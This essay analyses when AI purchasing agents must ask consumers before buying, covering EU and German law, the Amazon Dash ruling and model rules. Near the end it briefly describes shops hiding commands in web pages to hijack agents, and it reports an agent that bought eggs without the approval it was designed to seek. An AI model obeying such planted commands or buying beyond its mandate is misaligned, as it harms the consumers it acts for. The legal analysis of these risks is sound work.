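# When AI Purchasing Agents Must Check Back with the Consumer, and How Much They May Decide Alone

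## What it means to let software buy for you

An AI purchasing agent is software that can choose goods or services and enter into contracts for a consumer, with or without asking first. The firm that supplies the agent is its provider, and the seller is usually a different firm. The consumer gives the agent a mandate, a set of instructions and limits such as a product type, a maximum price or an end date. A check-back obligation is a duty to check with the consumer before acting or continuing to act. It can come from a law, a contract or the way the provider built the software.

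Software that buys for people is older than today's language models. In the late 1990s the MIT Media Lab ran Kasbah, an online marketplace where a person could create a buying agent, give it a maximum price and a deadline, and leave it to bargain with selling agents. Guttman, Moukas and Maes, in *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce*, a survey from the same laboratory, thought such software most suitable where people can easily express their preferences and a second-best purchase does little harm, a description that still fits dishwasher tablets much better than a family holiday.

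Most people who shop with AI today use it for advice. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 46% of consumers in the European Union used AI tools to discover products and 63% used them to compare offers. Some providers already sell agents that also complete the purchase.

### One purchase, stage by stage

In a household with a pod coffee machine, someone has to notice when the pods are running low, find out who sells them, pick a variety and a seller, agree to buy, pay, and send the box back if it is wrong. The household can hand any of these steps to software and do the rest itself.

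Detecting when a consumer needs something is easy to automate. The European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023), an interim report by an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, gives the example of a machine that counts the coffees it has made and orders new pods to match. A more refined version infers its owner's tastes from the varieties that run out fastest. Errors can start at this stage. If relatives who drink decaf visit for two weeks, the machine's count will look the same as if the owner's taste had changed.

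An agent can search far more customer reviews, user forums and product tests than a person would, but how widely it searches depends on the provider. An agent that came with the machine may order only from a trader connected with the manufacturer, so its search covers only one shop. The agent must then select one variety, quantity and seller from the results, which forces trade-offs that the household never put into words, such as whether a cheaper compatible pod is acceptable or whether saving €3 is worth a two-day delay.

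Nobody owes anything until the contracting stage, when the agent accepts an offer and the household becomes liable for the price. Consumer voice assistants in 2023 mostly left this step to the person, as the European Law Institute observed. Payment is a separate act that settles the debt, so an agent may have the power to do one without the other, for instance where the bank requires the customer's fingerprint before it releases the money.

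After delivery, an agent can compare what arrived with the order and start a return. Busch raises the possibility of a "withdrawal API" that would let software cancel a purchase, alongside the withdrawal button that EU law requires for human shoppers. Easy returns also reduce the need for checking before a purchase, because mistakes are easier to undo.

Mistakes also carry over into later steps. If the agent misreads the model of the coffee machine during the search, it will select, order and pay for pods that do not fit. Weitekamp (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 participants supervise agents through multi-step tasks and correct their errors. 81% of participants preferred checks along the way to a single check at the end, and the intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%. For the coffee order, asking the consumer early on to confirm the machine may help more than asking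 for approval just before payment.

### Four ways of bringing the person back

*When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) sorts agents into four levels. At the lowest level, the agent fills a cart and waits for the consumer's approval. At the second, it handles routine renewals under a spending cap. At the third, it makes purchases on an authority that the seller can verify, and at the highest, it carries out whole sequences of comparing, booking and paying. On this scale, agents with more autonomy need tighter limits, but there is more than one way to bring the consumer back into the process.

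| Form | The coffee order | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The agent proposes an order and buys only after a yes | No purchase |
| Conditional confirmation | The agent asks only when an order meets a set criterion, such as a total above €40 | Smaller orders go through, larger ones do not |
| Objection window | The agent announces the order and buys unless the person objects within, say, twelve hours | The purchase goes through |
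| Renewed consent | The agent's permission lapses after, say, six months or a price rise, unless the person gives it again | Purchases continue until the permission lapses, then stop |

Under full delegation, the agent buys within the limits of its mandate without asking about individual purchases. If the mandate has a €40 cap, the agent cannot buy anything that costs more. Under conditional confirmation with a €40 threshold, the agent can still buy more expensive items, but it must ask the consumer first.

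The right-hand column shows much of the practical difference. A distracted consumer who has to confirm each purchase may run out of coffee, while one who only has a window to object may get pods they don't want. The European Law Institute preferred the right to object because having to approve every contract fits poorly with the purpose of automation. It envisaged an alert on the consumer's phone and a brief period to react before the contract became binding. This is persuasive for coffee pods, but much less so for a purchase that would hurt the consumer, because the institute held that someone who misses the alert and fails to object is generally bound.

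Conditional confirmation lets the person divide purchases into those two kinds in advance. The European Commission's proposal of November 2026 for a Digital Fairness Act would offer it as one of three settings, between confirming every contract and confirming none, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). Renewed consent applies to the mandate itself. A household that gave away its coffee machine in March and forgot about the agent would be asked whether to renew the mandate, without having to confirm every box of pods.

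### Attribution: whose contract is it?

Attribution is the legal rule that decides whether an agent's actions bind the consumer. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot owe the seller money. If the agent buys the coffee pods a household wanted, at a price within its mandate, the purchase clearly binds the household. The question is harder if the agent orders 500 pods when the household wanted 50.

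In 2023 the European Law Institute treated everything the agent does as the consumer's own act, so the household owes the seller for all 500. If nobody could have anticipated the agent's behaviour, the household must seek a remedy from the agent's provider, under their separate contract, though national rules on mistake may still undo the purchase. The institute thought it justified to attribute the agent's acts to consumers only if they keep real control, with a chance to approve or stop a purchase, the power to change the agent's settings, and a right to switch it off. Check-back is thus part of the reason for holding the consumer to the contract. The institute's 2025 model rules are less strict and limit attribution where the agent departs from reasonable expectations, according to its *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025).

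Rida starts instead from the ordinary law of agency, under which a representative binds the person it acts for only within the authority given. If the consumer authorised 50 pods, the seller generally cannot enforce an order for 500. The exception is apparent authority, which applies when the seller could reasonably believe that the agent had the power it used. On either approach the provider may end up paying for the error, but the approaches differ in who bears the loss until then. That is the main concern for a consumer who would have to sue a software company to recover a few hundred euros.

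American law has had rules on this since 1999, when the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for the states, defined an "electronic agent" as a program that can act "without review or action by an individual". A contract made through such a program can bind its user. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* gives the example of a shopper and a retailer who agree on a spending limit for the shopper's agent and a check on that limit. If the retailer skips the check and the agent overspends, the shopper may have grounds to reverse the transaction, which could leave the retailer with the loss.

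### The decision comes earlier

Most protections in EU consumer law apply around the moment the contract is formed, which Busch calls the "magical moment". The seller must provide information just before it, the buyer must expressly acknowledge the duty to pay, and the buyer often has a right to withdraw afterwards. These rules presuppose a person at the screen. A consumer who delegates to an agent makes the important choices earlier, while setting it up, by fixing a maximum price or naming acceptable sellers. Busch expects the focus of the law to shift towards this setup stage and the design of the agent.

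Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* describes a user who authorises an agent in broad terms, days or weeks before a purchase, and never sees the checkout page. The agent picks the merchant later, the terms may appear only at the time of purchase, and the agent may substitute another product if the preferred one has sold out.

Protecting the consumer only at setup is difficult because some of the relevant facts do not exist yet when the person chooses the settings. A household that sets up an agent in January knows what coffee it likes, but not which seller the agent will find in June or what that seller's terms will be. Better settings cannot fully close this gap. A check-back lets the person see the actual offer before the agent accepts it, at least for the purchases where that matters. Busch sees a case for fairly light rules where people confirm each transaction. If they do not, he wants stronger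 design requirements, possibly with mandatory "circuit-breakers" that require human confirmation above a certain value or for certain kinds of product.

### When asking pays

Asking about everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent. A simple rule shows where the line might fall. Let p be the chance that a purchase is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the chance that the person catches the error when asked, and c the cost of the interruption. If the agent just buys, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks first, the person catches a share d of the errors, which brings the expected loss down to p × (1 − d) × L, but the interruption adds c. Asking is cheaper when

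p × L × d > c

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of purchases are wrong, that the person catches half of these errors when asked, and that each interruption costs €0.25 (one minute at €15 an hour). Asking about a €15 grocery item saves 0.02 × €15 × 0.5 = €0.15 on average, which is less than the interruption costs, so the agent should not ask. Asking about a non-refundable €600 flight saves €6 on average, so the agent should ask.

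With these numbers, the break-even point is a loss of €25. The loss, L, can be much smaller than the price. If a shop will take back a €600 washing machine at a total cost to the buyer of €20, only €20 is at stake, so a question saves €0.20 and the agent can go ahead without asking. For a €15 birthday present with a 30% chance of being wrong, a question saves €2.25, so the agent should ask. A rule to ask about everything priced above €25 would be easy to understand, but price is only a rough measure of risk.

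The same arithmetic can compare forms of check-back. Suppose a notice with an objection window costs only €0.05 and catches only 20% of errors, both because people can ignore it. On the grocery item, it saves €0.06, slightly more than it costs, whereas a request for confirmation cost more than it saved. On the flight, the notice produces a net saving of €2.35, compared with €5.75 for confirmation.

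*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the reasoning behind the rule to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966 on the value of information, which measures information by how much it improves the decision that follows. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a fuller version for language-model assistants. Their system keeps several guesses about what the user wants, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks only if the expected result is better than acting at once, after accounting for the burden of asking. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied users' preferences 56–59% of the time, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It even beat a version that always asked. In a separate question-answering test where users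 could easily correct the assistant afterwards, it often found that asking first gained nothing, as in the washing machine example. The users in these experiments were themselves language models, so the results support asking selectively but don't show how much interruption real people will tolerate.

People also tend to approve requests without reading them when the requests come often, which is called approval fatigue. In the formula, this lowers d, the share of errors that the person catches. If d drops from 50% to 5%, the break-even loss in the example rises from €25 to €250. Frequent questions about groceries can therefore make the person less likely to catch an error in a flight booking.

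So the agent cannot judge each question on its own. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves a version of this for several agents that share one person's attention. The best question to answer next depends on all the questions waiting, and no ranking worked out separately for each agent is optimal. Across 864 simulated cases, the paper's coordination method cut total costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The agents can also search existing records before asking, just as a household's old orders might show whether it accepts compatible pods. Each failed search makes the next one less promising, until asking is better. The model assumes, however, that the person always answers correctly, which fatigue makes less likely.

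The formula treats what the person wants as a fixed fact that the agent either gets right or gets wrong, but tastes change. If an agent reorders the same pods for three years without asking, each order will look like a success, and its estimate of p will stay low partly because it never gave the person a chance to object.

The formula also treats the person's involvement only as a burden. That is right for dishwasher tablets, but a person may enjoy choosing a present or a bottle of wine. For someone who likes choosing, c is below zero, and the agent should check with them even when it is almost certainly right. Rida worries about the general shift from "I choose" to "the AI agent chooses for me". L also covers only the household's own loss, not the effects of its delegated purchases on other buyers and sellers.

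## Duties to ask before AI: the law of mandate and the Amazon Dash ruling

People bought things through other people long before they did so through software, and the law had to settle when a representative may use their own judgement. German law answers this unusually directly. Its Civil Code uses "mandate" broadly, for the whole arrangement in which one person looks after another's affairs.

Under section 665, in the English text of *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, a representative may depart from instructions only if he can assume that the person who gave them would approve if she knew the facts. Even then, he must tell her beforehand and wait for her decision, unless waiting would be dangerous.

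If a neighbour agrees to buy 50 pods of a particular coffee for at most €20 and the shop has only a different roast, he has to call the household before buying it, even if he feels sure they would accept it. The exception fits someone who has to book a particular flight for a stranded friend, finds it full, and sees one seat left on the next one.

If the neighbour finds the right roast for €18, he buys it without asking. Section 665 is therefore a form of conditional confirmation. The representative must ask only before departing from the instructions, and may not depart from them if the principal doesn't answer.

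Someone who acts for another person without instructions has a similar duty. Under section 681, in *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation*, he must notify that person as soon as he can and wait for a decision unless delay is dangerous. Swiss law also limits what a representative may do under a general mandate. According to droit-bilingue.ch's *Obligationenrecht*, he needs special authority to sell land or make gifts.

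These rules probably do not bind an AI purchasing agent directly. Only its provider could owe such a duty, for instance by promising to buy on the consumer's behalf, and a provider that merely supplies a tool will deny having promised that. Section 665 also has little effect when the instructions are vague, because a neighbour told only to "get some coffee" has almost nothing to depart from.

### What carries over from American agency law

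In American law, what an agent may do under vague instructions depends on his authority. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of the case law, an agent has the authority he reasonably believes the principal (the person he acts for) has granted him.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, illustrate this with an assistant whose boss says at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do this, leaving the boss to pay the higher price, because the boss stressed urgency and set no price limit.

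The Restatement also requires agents to act only within their authority, take reasonable care, put the principal's interests first and pass on information they gain. As Desai and Riedl present them, these duties don't include a general rule to stop and ask like the one in section 665. Much of the incentive to ask is financial. An agent gets his expenses back if he stays within his authority, but may become liable for the deal himself if he exceeds it. An assistant who doubts whether $150 is acceptable therefore has good reason to call the boss first.

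Software has no such reason because it has no pay to lose, and the analogy fails most clearly here. Software also cannot consent to work for someone, and agency law requires consent from both sides. Desai and Riedl therefore use agency law as a list of problems for designers to solve, but oppose treating software as a legal agent. They worry that companies would use that status to escape responsibility. Air Canada tried something similar after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline did not want to give. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

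Software can be better than a human agent at reporting back, because a provider can build the report into the program, while a human may ignore the duty. Desai and Riedl describe a shopper, Marla, who wants the best phonograph under $500. Her agent compares several shops, recommends a phonograph at $399 and buys it only after she agrees. Her bank can send an alert for any payment above $250, and she can dispute the charge afterwards.

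They are less convincing about what happens when nobody has set a limit. In their second example, Marla asks for books on an obscure theory and forgets to name a maximum price. The agent finds a copy that a price war between two pricing algorithms has driven up to $24 million, and the card company declines the payment. The card company would probably have approved a $900 copy, though, because a credit limit reflects how much Marla can borrow and is a poor guide to what she would pay for a book. Desai and Riedl themselves mention a Washington Post reporter whose OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs without asking, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before significant or irreversible actions.

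Desai and Riedl also discuss loyalty, which matters even when a purchase stays within the consumer's limits. Suppose Marla's agent may spend up to $450 on the phonograph and buys one for $350, while another shop sells the identical model for $300. The agent's provider may earn a commission from the more expensive shop. Marla's instructions give her no ground for complaint, and a request to confirm would not have helped much if it showed only the $350 offer. A human agent who steered her to the more expensive shop for his own gain would breach his duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl want developers to train agents to avoid such conflicts of interest. They note that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked the deploying company's instructions above the user's, and they argue that such software would legally be that company's agent.

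Desai and Riedl distinguish between asking what an instruction covers, when the agent receives it, and asking for approval, just before the agent acts. They also suggest that the agent explain its plan before taking any step that it cannot reverse. A message such as "I chose the $150 courier because you said it was urgent and gave no limit" lets the boss correct the misunderstanding while that is still easy. This explanation is similar to the telephone call that section 665 requires, except that the agent gives it even when it sees no departure from its instructions.

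### The button on the washing machine

The best-known European ruling on simplified reordering, by Munich's Higher Regional Court, concerned the Amazon Dash Button, a device with no intelligence (OLG München, 2019). According to the judgment, the button was a small plastic switch that a household could stick next to the dishwasher. It cost €4.99, which Amazon credited against purchases. The customer connected it to the home network through Amazon's shopping app and chose a product there, with its price and quantity on the screen. After that, one press ordered the product, even with the phone switched off.

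Amazon's terms allowed the price, taxes, delivery costs and supplier to change between orders, and each order used the offer current at the time. Customers also authorised Amazon to send a suitable substitute if the product had sold out. The clause reproduced in OLG München's *Unzulässigkeit des Angebots eines "Dash Buttons" für Bestellungen bei Amazon* (2019) limited substitutes to the same type of product and the same brand, for example in a slightly different pack size. The news report *Court orders Amazon to end Wi-Fi button purchases in Germany* (2019) described the clause more broadly, saying that even the brand could change.

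The consumer centre of North Rhine-Westphalia (Verbraucherzentrale NRW), a publicly recognised consumer association, sent Amazon a warning and then sued. It won at first instance on 1 March 2018. In its press release *Amazons Dash Button bricht Gesetze auf Knopfdruck* (2018), the centre complained that customers got too little information about the goods and their price. Amazon argued, among other things, that dash orders fell under an exception for household goods that traders deliver on regular rounds. The Higher Regional Court rejected Amazon's appeal on 10 January 2019.

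The court found two breaches in the ordering process. The button did not carry the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally clear phrase, and the customer did not receive the main characteristics of the product and its total price immediately before ordering. The court also struck down the clauses on changed offers and substitutes because they were not transparent.

Amazon showed customers a price when they set up the button and sent a notice to their phones after each order. Stadler and Königseder report that the first-instance court considered the later notice irrelevant and held that information given at installation could not count for subsequent orders. According to svlaw.at, customers could also cancel in the app within 15 minutes at no cost, but a single press was still enough to place the order. The cancellation period was in effect an objection window, but it did not make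 the button lawful.

The customer also could not waive these protections in advance. Amazon's terms chose the law of Luxembourg, where the company has its seat, but OLG München applied the German rules because a trader cannot contract out of them to the consumer's disadvantage. A standing permission to buy therefore cannot remove them either. If a household agrees in January to receive no price information in June, the trader must still provide it.

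Amazon called the ruling wrong and tried to take it to the Federal Court of Justice, which dismissed the attempt as inadmissible on 13 October 2020. Amazon had already stopped selling the buttons in 2019. In Austria, the consumer association VKI sued over orders placed through the Dash Button and through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. According to VKI (2021), the Vienna Commercial Court found that customers lacked information on the product, the total price and their right to withdraw, and did not expressly confirm that they were placing an order they had to pay for. Amazon withdrew its appeal.

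### The order-button rule

Both cases concern Article 8(2) of the EU's 2011 Consumer Rights Directive, which applies to contracts concluded electronically that oblige the consumer to pay. Directly before the consumer orders, the trader must clearly display the product's main characteristics, the total price and, where relevant, the contract's duration. The consumer must then explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay. If ordering involves a button "or a similar function", its label must state this obligation unambiguously. If the trader fails to secure the acknowledgement, the contract does not bind the consumer.

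The EU Court of Justice read the rule broadly in *Conny* (C-400/22), decided on 30 May 2024. Conny is a German company that pursues landlords who charge too much rent. Tenants signed up by clicking a button on its website and owed a fee only if Conny succeeded. The landlord's side in one case argued that the tenant's contract with Conny was invalid because the button had not mentioned payment. The Court held that the button must mention payment even if the duty to pay depends on a later event. It added that the tenant may choose to keep the contract, so the rule protects consumers without forcing them out of contracts they want.

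German courts have not always been so strict. A ruling published by Gesetze Bayern (2020), the Bavarian state's legal database, describes the label's purpose as protecting people from taking on a debt without realising it. Someone who already owes one payment still needs a warning before entering a different kind of paid contract. OLG München (2026) used the same idea to limit the protection, holding that a man who had visited an online shop to buy a car could not rely on the button saying only "order", because he obviously knew the car would cost money.

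By that reasoning, the missing label on the Dash Button looks like a minor fault, because consumers who put a detergent button on their washing machine know that they must pay for the detergent. The reasoning does not extend to the missing price, since they may still not know how much they must pay.

### A machine that needs no press

A coffee machine that counts its own pods and reorders them has no button to label, and the result under Article 8(2) depends on what counts as the order.

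If the household places its order when it sets up the machine, one click on a properly labelled button might cover everything that follows. *Conny* supports at least part of this reading, because it requires a warning at sign-up even when the duty to pay depends on a future event, such as the pods running low. A machine that always sends the same 50 pods for €20 resembles an ordinary subscription, and the household can learn all the essentials at the start. But if the price moves with the market, or the agent may pick a different seller each time, the sign-up screen cannot show the total. A formula for calculating the price might be enough in some cases, but a household that agrees to "the best available price" learns very little about what it will pay.

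The alternative is to treat each reorder as a separate order, which would require the seller to provide the price every time. The Munich court took this view of each press of the Dash Button, even though a person chose when to press it. The European Law Institute said in 2023 that sellers' information duties should continue to apply when a consumer uses software, even if the software can find the facts itself. The seller could send the price to the coffee machine in a form that software can process.

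The remaining question is whether a person must acknowledge the payment. If the machine's actions count as the household's own, software that activates a correctly labelled function may satisfy the wording even if nobody in the household sees the warning, which defeats its purpose. If a person must do so, someone has to confirm each order of pods, and the machine can no longer reorder by itself. The Austrian case suggests that removing the button would not avoid this problem, because the court applied the duty to confirm to spoken orders too.

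A ruling about a membership website makes compliance even harder. LG München I's *Verpflichtung bei Angeboten im Netz hinreichend auf die zahlungspflichtige Bestellung hinzuweisen* (2023) required the information and the button to be visible together at normal screen resolution, without scrolling. It is unclear what this would mean for an appliance without a screen. Rules written for AI agents, such as the European Law Institute's model rules of 2025 and Article 26 of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act, respond to this difficulty.

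### Surprise or convenience

The lawyer Becker (2019) defends the ruling in *Verbot von Amazon Dash-Button*. He calls pressing the button a lottery, because the press might come months after set-up and the price and product can change in the meantime. In his view, earlier consent cannot cure this. He compares the button to the surprise parcels that a German mail-order firm used to sell, whose buyers at least knew they were ordering a surprise. Becker overstates the risk when he imagines Persil arriving instead of Ariel, since the clause excluded other brands. His point about price still holds, as does his argument that the right to withdraw is not enough protection. The customer has to declare the withdrawal, prove it if necessary, send the goods back in time and sometimes pay for the return. Few people will do that over a €3 increase on detergent, so a seller could impose one and face few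 returns.

Shah reported that Amazon called the ruling "hostile to innovation" and said it stopped customers from judging for themselves whether the button was convenient. Bitkom's *Neue digitale Geschäftsmodelle im Handel brauchen einen innovationsfreundlichen Rechtsrahmen* (2018), a paper from the German digital industry's association, had already cited the first judgment as proof that the law was too rigid. Techdirt's *Amazon Dash Buttons Ruled Illegal In Germany* also objected, because many people evidently found the buttons useful even though its writer did not. These objections have some merit. Nobody had to have a Dash Button, and customers who used one had installed the app, picked the product and mounted the switch to avoid looking at a screen each time they ordered.

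According to Competition Policy International, the head of the consumer centre, Wolfgang Schuldzinski, answered that his organisation welcomes innovation unless it puts consumers at a disadvantage and makes prices hard to compare. A customer who never sees the price has nothing to prompt a comparison with other shops. The harm builds up over many orders, and a household that enjoys the convenience may not notice it.

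The convenience argument is strong as long as nothing has changed. If the detergent costs what it did last time, a question only interrupts the household. But suppose the price has risen by €3 and there is a 30% chance that the household would now rather buy elsewhere. If the household again catches half of such cases when asked, a question saves on average 0.3 × €3 × 0.5 = €0.45, more than the €0.25 cost of an interruption. Section 665 would produce roughly the same result, with the agent buying on the agreed terms and checking back with the household if they no longer hold.

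A neighbour with a mandate, however, acts for the household. Amazon's substitution clause used the language of mandate by having the customer "authorise" a replacement, but the seller, who profits from the sale, chose it. There is a good case for letting a household set a price range in advance and skip the questions within it, provided that the seller cannot change the limits. The order-button rule has no such exception and requires the seller to show the price before every order, whether the price has doubled or stayed the same.

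## The European Law Institute's model rules of 2025

The order-button rule assumes that a person places every order. The European Law Institute spent three years drafting rules for purchases in which a digital assistant places the order. Its fellows adopted them on 15 April 2025 as the Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts.

The institute has members from 64 countries, according to the association of European land registries (ELRA, 2025), but it can only recommend laws. Christian Twigg-Flesner, who led the drafting, said in the European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) that he hoped legislators would use the 25 articles to update their consumer laws. Consumers cannot rely on the articles in court until a legislature does so. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's *The Role of Soft Law in Digital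 Regulation* therefore lists them as soft law, meaning texts that guide people without binding them. She and Busch are two of the four "reporters" who wrote the rules, so Busch is partly recommending his own work when he recommends them to EU lawmakers.

In the rules, an AI purchasing agent is a "digital assistant" and its provider a "supplier". Marie Jull Sørensen, another reporter, presented the main articles at a webinar in June 2025. According to the European Law Institute's summary, she began by distinguishing two contracts. Contract I is between the consumer and the provider, and covers the agent, even if it is built into an appliance. Contract II is between the consumer and the seller, and covers whatever the agent buys.

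Suppose Clara has an agent from a software company and tells it to find a vacuum cleaner for at most €250. If the vacuum cleaner arrives broken, she has a claim against the shop under Contract II, whereas if the agent misread her instructions, her complaint is about the software, under Contract I. Existing EU consumer law covers the shop extensively and the software company much less, and most of the new duties fall on the software company.

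### Article 6 and the sleeping consumer

Article 6 sets out the check-back obligation, under which the provider must build in a confirmation model or an objection model, or let the consumer "opt out entirely", as the institute's summary puts it.

At 11 p.m. Clara's agent finds a suitable vacuum cleaner for €180. The offer ends at 7 a.m., when the price goes back to €220. Clara is asleep and does not wake until 7:30 a.m.

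Under the confirmation model, the agent sends Clara the offer and waits. She doesn't answer, so it buys nothing. She misses a saving of €40 and has no obvious claim against anyone for it, but she doesn't owe anyone money either.

Under the objection model, the agent announces that it will buy the vacuum cleaner at 7 a.m. unless the consumer objects. She doesn't, and she wakes up owing the shop €180. That is fine if she still wants it, but if her sister offered her an old one over dinner, she has to deal with a purchase she didn't need. Under the institute's 2023 report, a consumer who missed the alert was generally still bound by the contract. EU law usually lets her withdraw from an online purchase of goods within 14 days, but she may have to pay for the return.

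Illness makes the difference larger. If Clara spends ten days in hospital, an agent that needs confirmation stops buying everything, including the cat food her neighbour is relying on. An agent with an objection window keeps buying the cat food, along with anything else it decides she needs. The confirmation model protects people who don't respond, but approval fatigue leads people to agree without reading. If Clara taps "yes" that way, the confirmation model gives her no more protection than the objection model would have.

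Which model is better for a silent consumer depends on what she would have said. Let q be the chance that she would have refused the purchase, L her loss if the agent makes an unwanted purchase, and M her loss if it fails to make a wanted one. When she doesn't respond, the objection model costs her less if

q × L < (1 − q) × M

For the vacuum cleaner, M is the €40 saving. If sending it back costs €20 in postage and trouble, the objection model is better unless the chance of a refusal is above two thirds. Booking a non-refundable €180 hotel room today instead of tomorrow would also save €40, but L rises to €180, so the objection model is better only if the chance of a refusal is below about 18%. The chance may be that low if the agent has Clara's plans, but probably not if it is guessing her holiday dates.

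A longer objection window would help Clara, but it would also leave more time for the price to change. The provider could instead start the window only once she has opened the alert. That would protect her while she is asleep or in hospital, but having to wait for her to open a message would remove much of the convenience that made the objection model attractive.

According to the institute's summary, the article lets the provider choose which of the two models to build, and this seems to me the article's weakest point. A provider that earns a commission on each sale gets paid when the consumer doesn't respond under the objection model, but not under the confirmation model. Both models also treat cat food and hotel rooms alike unless the provider distinguishes them. An earlier set of the institute's principles, which Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell lists in her slides, included human review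 of significant decisions and a risk-based approach. A conditional confirmation setting, like the circuit-breakers Busch suggests for purchases above a certain value or of certain kinds, would put both into practice.

The opt-out presumably lets the consumer do without either check, which amounts to full delegation. It could also mean opting out of automated buying, but then it would hardly be an alternative to the two models. Under full delegation, Clara would get no message at 11 p.m. and would find the vacuum cleaner among her orders the next day. She would then rely on the rest of the rules for protection.

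### Duties that apply when nobody is asked

Article 12 requires providers to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Suppose the shop selling the €180 vacuum cleaner pays Clara's provider a commission of 8%, or €14.40, while another shop sells the same machine for €165 and pays no commission. An alert stating the €14.40 commission and the €15 price difference would give Clara the information she needs, whereas a sentence in the set-up screens saying that the provider "may receive commissions" would give her very little about this purchase. If she has opted out of alerts, she won't see the commission or the lower price until after she has paid.

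Disclosure is also a weaker duty than the loyalty that American law requires of a human agent. Busch seems to accept that disclosure may not be enough. He points out that consumers find it harder to detect bias in an agent's choice than in a search ranking, where EU law already requires some transparency, and he suggests that providers may also need "loyalty by design" obligations. He would also distinguish between kinds of agent. A marketplace has an obvious reason to make its agent favour the marketplace's own goods. An agent built into a phone's operating system could become the only way the phone's owner shops, and disclosure would be little help to an owner with no alternative.

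Article 15 requires a provider that becomes aware of a problematic trading partner to warn its users. The provider is well placed to do this because it can see many customers' purchases at once. If 200 customers' agents have ordered from a shop that never delivers, the provider can see the pattern, while each customer sees only one late parcel. As summarised, though, the duty applies only once the provider knows about the problem, which gives a careless provider an advantage over one that monitors complaints. And if a consumer is asleep when the warning arrives, it helps her only if the agent also stops buying from the shop until she has read it.

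Sellers have duties too. Article 23(a) is directed against interfaces that distort the agent's work. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI Provides Framework on the Use of Automated Decision-Making in B2C Context*, the 2023 interim report already included protecting digital assistants from manipulation among its eight principles. EU law restricts "dark patterns", designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, but those rules were written with human weaknesses in mind. A countdown timer or a message that shames the shopper for declining an offer may have little effect on software. Busch gives examples of tricks that work on agents rather than people, such as changing a product photo in ways no person would notice so that the agent misreads it, or hiding commands in a web page to hijack the agent. He counts the lack of any EU rule against manipulating agents among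 the most urgent gaps in consumer law.

Check-back does little against this kind of trick. If hidden text on a shop's page has led Clara's agent to rate a mediocre vacuum cleaner as the best on the market, the agent will repeat that claim when it asks her to confirm the purchase, and she will have no reason to doubt it. Ordinary salesmanship will be harder to deal with under Article 23(a). Shops have long arranged their pages to rank well in search engines, and they will do the same for agents. A court would have to draw a line somewhere between a well-organised product description and a hidden command.

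### Purchases that nobody expected

Article 22 limits attribution when an agent's behaviour departs from reasonable expectations, for instance because of a malfunction. In the earlier example of an agent that orders 500 coffee pods when the household wanted 50, the household would have a good argument that the order isn't its own.

The Institute's rules can be compared with the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. A model law is a text that countries can enact, with or without changes. This one covers contracts of every kind, and its main purpose is to make them valid. Under Article 5, nobody can escape a contract solely because no human reviewed it (UNCITRAL, 2024).

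Article 7 covers attribution. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an act, that procedure applies. Otherwise the act is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL's guide to the law lists several factors that help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not know what the system was doing at the time. Under Article 7(3), a surprising result alone is not enough to deny attribution.

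That last rule and Article 22 only look like opposites because they use "attribution" for different things. UNCITRAL only wants to establish that the act is legally a person's, since it cannot be the software's. Whether that person must then pay depends on other law, such as the rules on mistake. The institute's rules, by contrast, release the consumer by limiting attribution itself.

UNCITRAL's Article 8 covers unexpected acts by an agent. It is optional because some negotiators thought existing law was adequate and feared interfering with it. Under Article 8, the seller may not rely on the agent's act if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. The institute's summary of Article 22 mentions only the buyer's expectations, and this difference determines who pays in some ordinary cases.

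| What the agent does | Model rules, Article 22 | UNCITRAL, Article 7 alone | UNCITRAL, Articles 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders 500 pods, not 50, from a shop that also supplies offices | Household probably need not pay | Household pays, unless other law helps | Household pays, because the shop had no reason to notice |
| Orders 50,000 pods | Household probably need not pay | Household pays, unless other law helps | Shop cannot rely on the order |
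| Orders 500 pods because the shop hid a command in its page | Household probably need not pay | Household pays, unless other law helps | Shop cannot rely on the order |
| Pays €21 for pods that cost €20 last time, with no limit set | Household pays | Household pays | Household pays |

The two approaches differ in the first row. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business trading through an automated system bears the risk of what the system does, and Article 8 softens this only where the other side could see that something was wrong. That principle is sensible for a commodities firm, which chose its software and can test it, but much less convincing for Clara. Because the Model Law gives way to consumer protection rules, a country could enact it for everyone and add Article 22 for consumers.

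Both texts depend on what a person could reasonably expect, which is hard to judge because AI agents are known to make mistakes. If the provider says at set-up that the agent sometimes gets quantities wrong, is an order for 500 pods still unexpected? UNCITRAL's guide treats information about the system as relevant but not necessarily decisive, because the user may not have understood it well enough. I think that is right, since otherwise a provider could remove the protection with a disclaimer.

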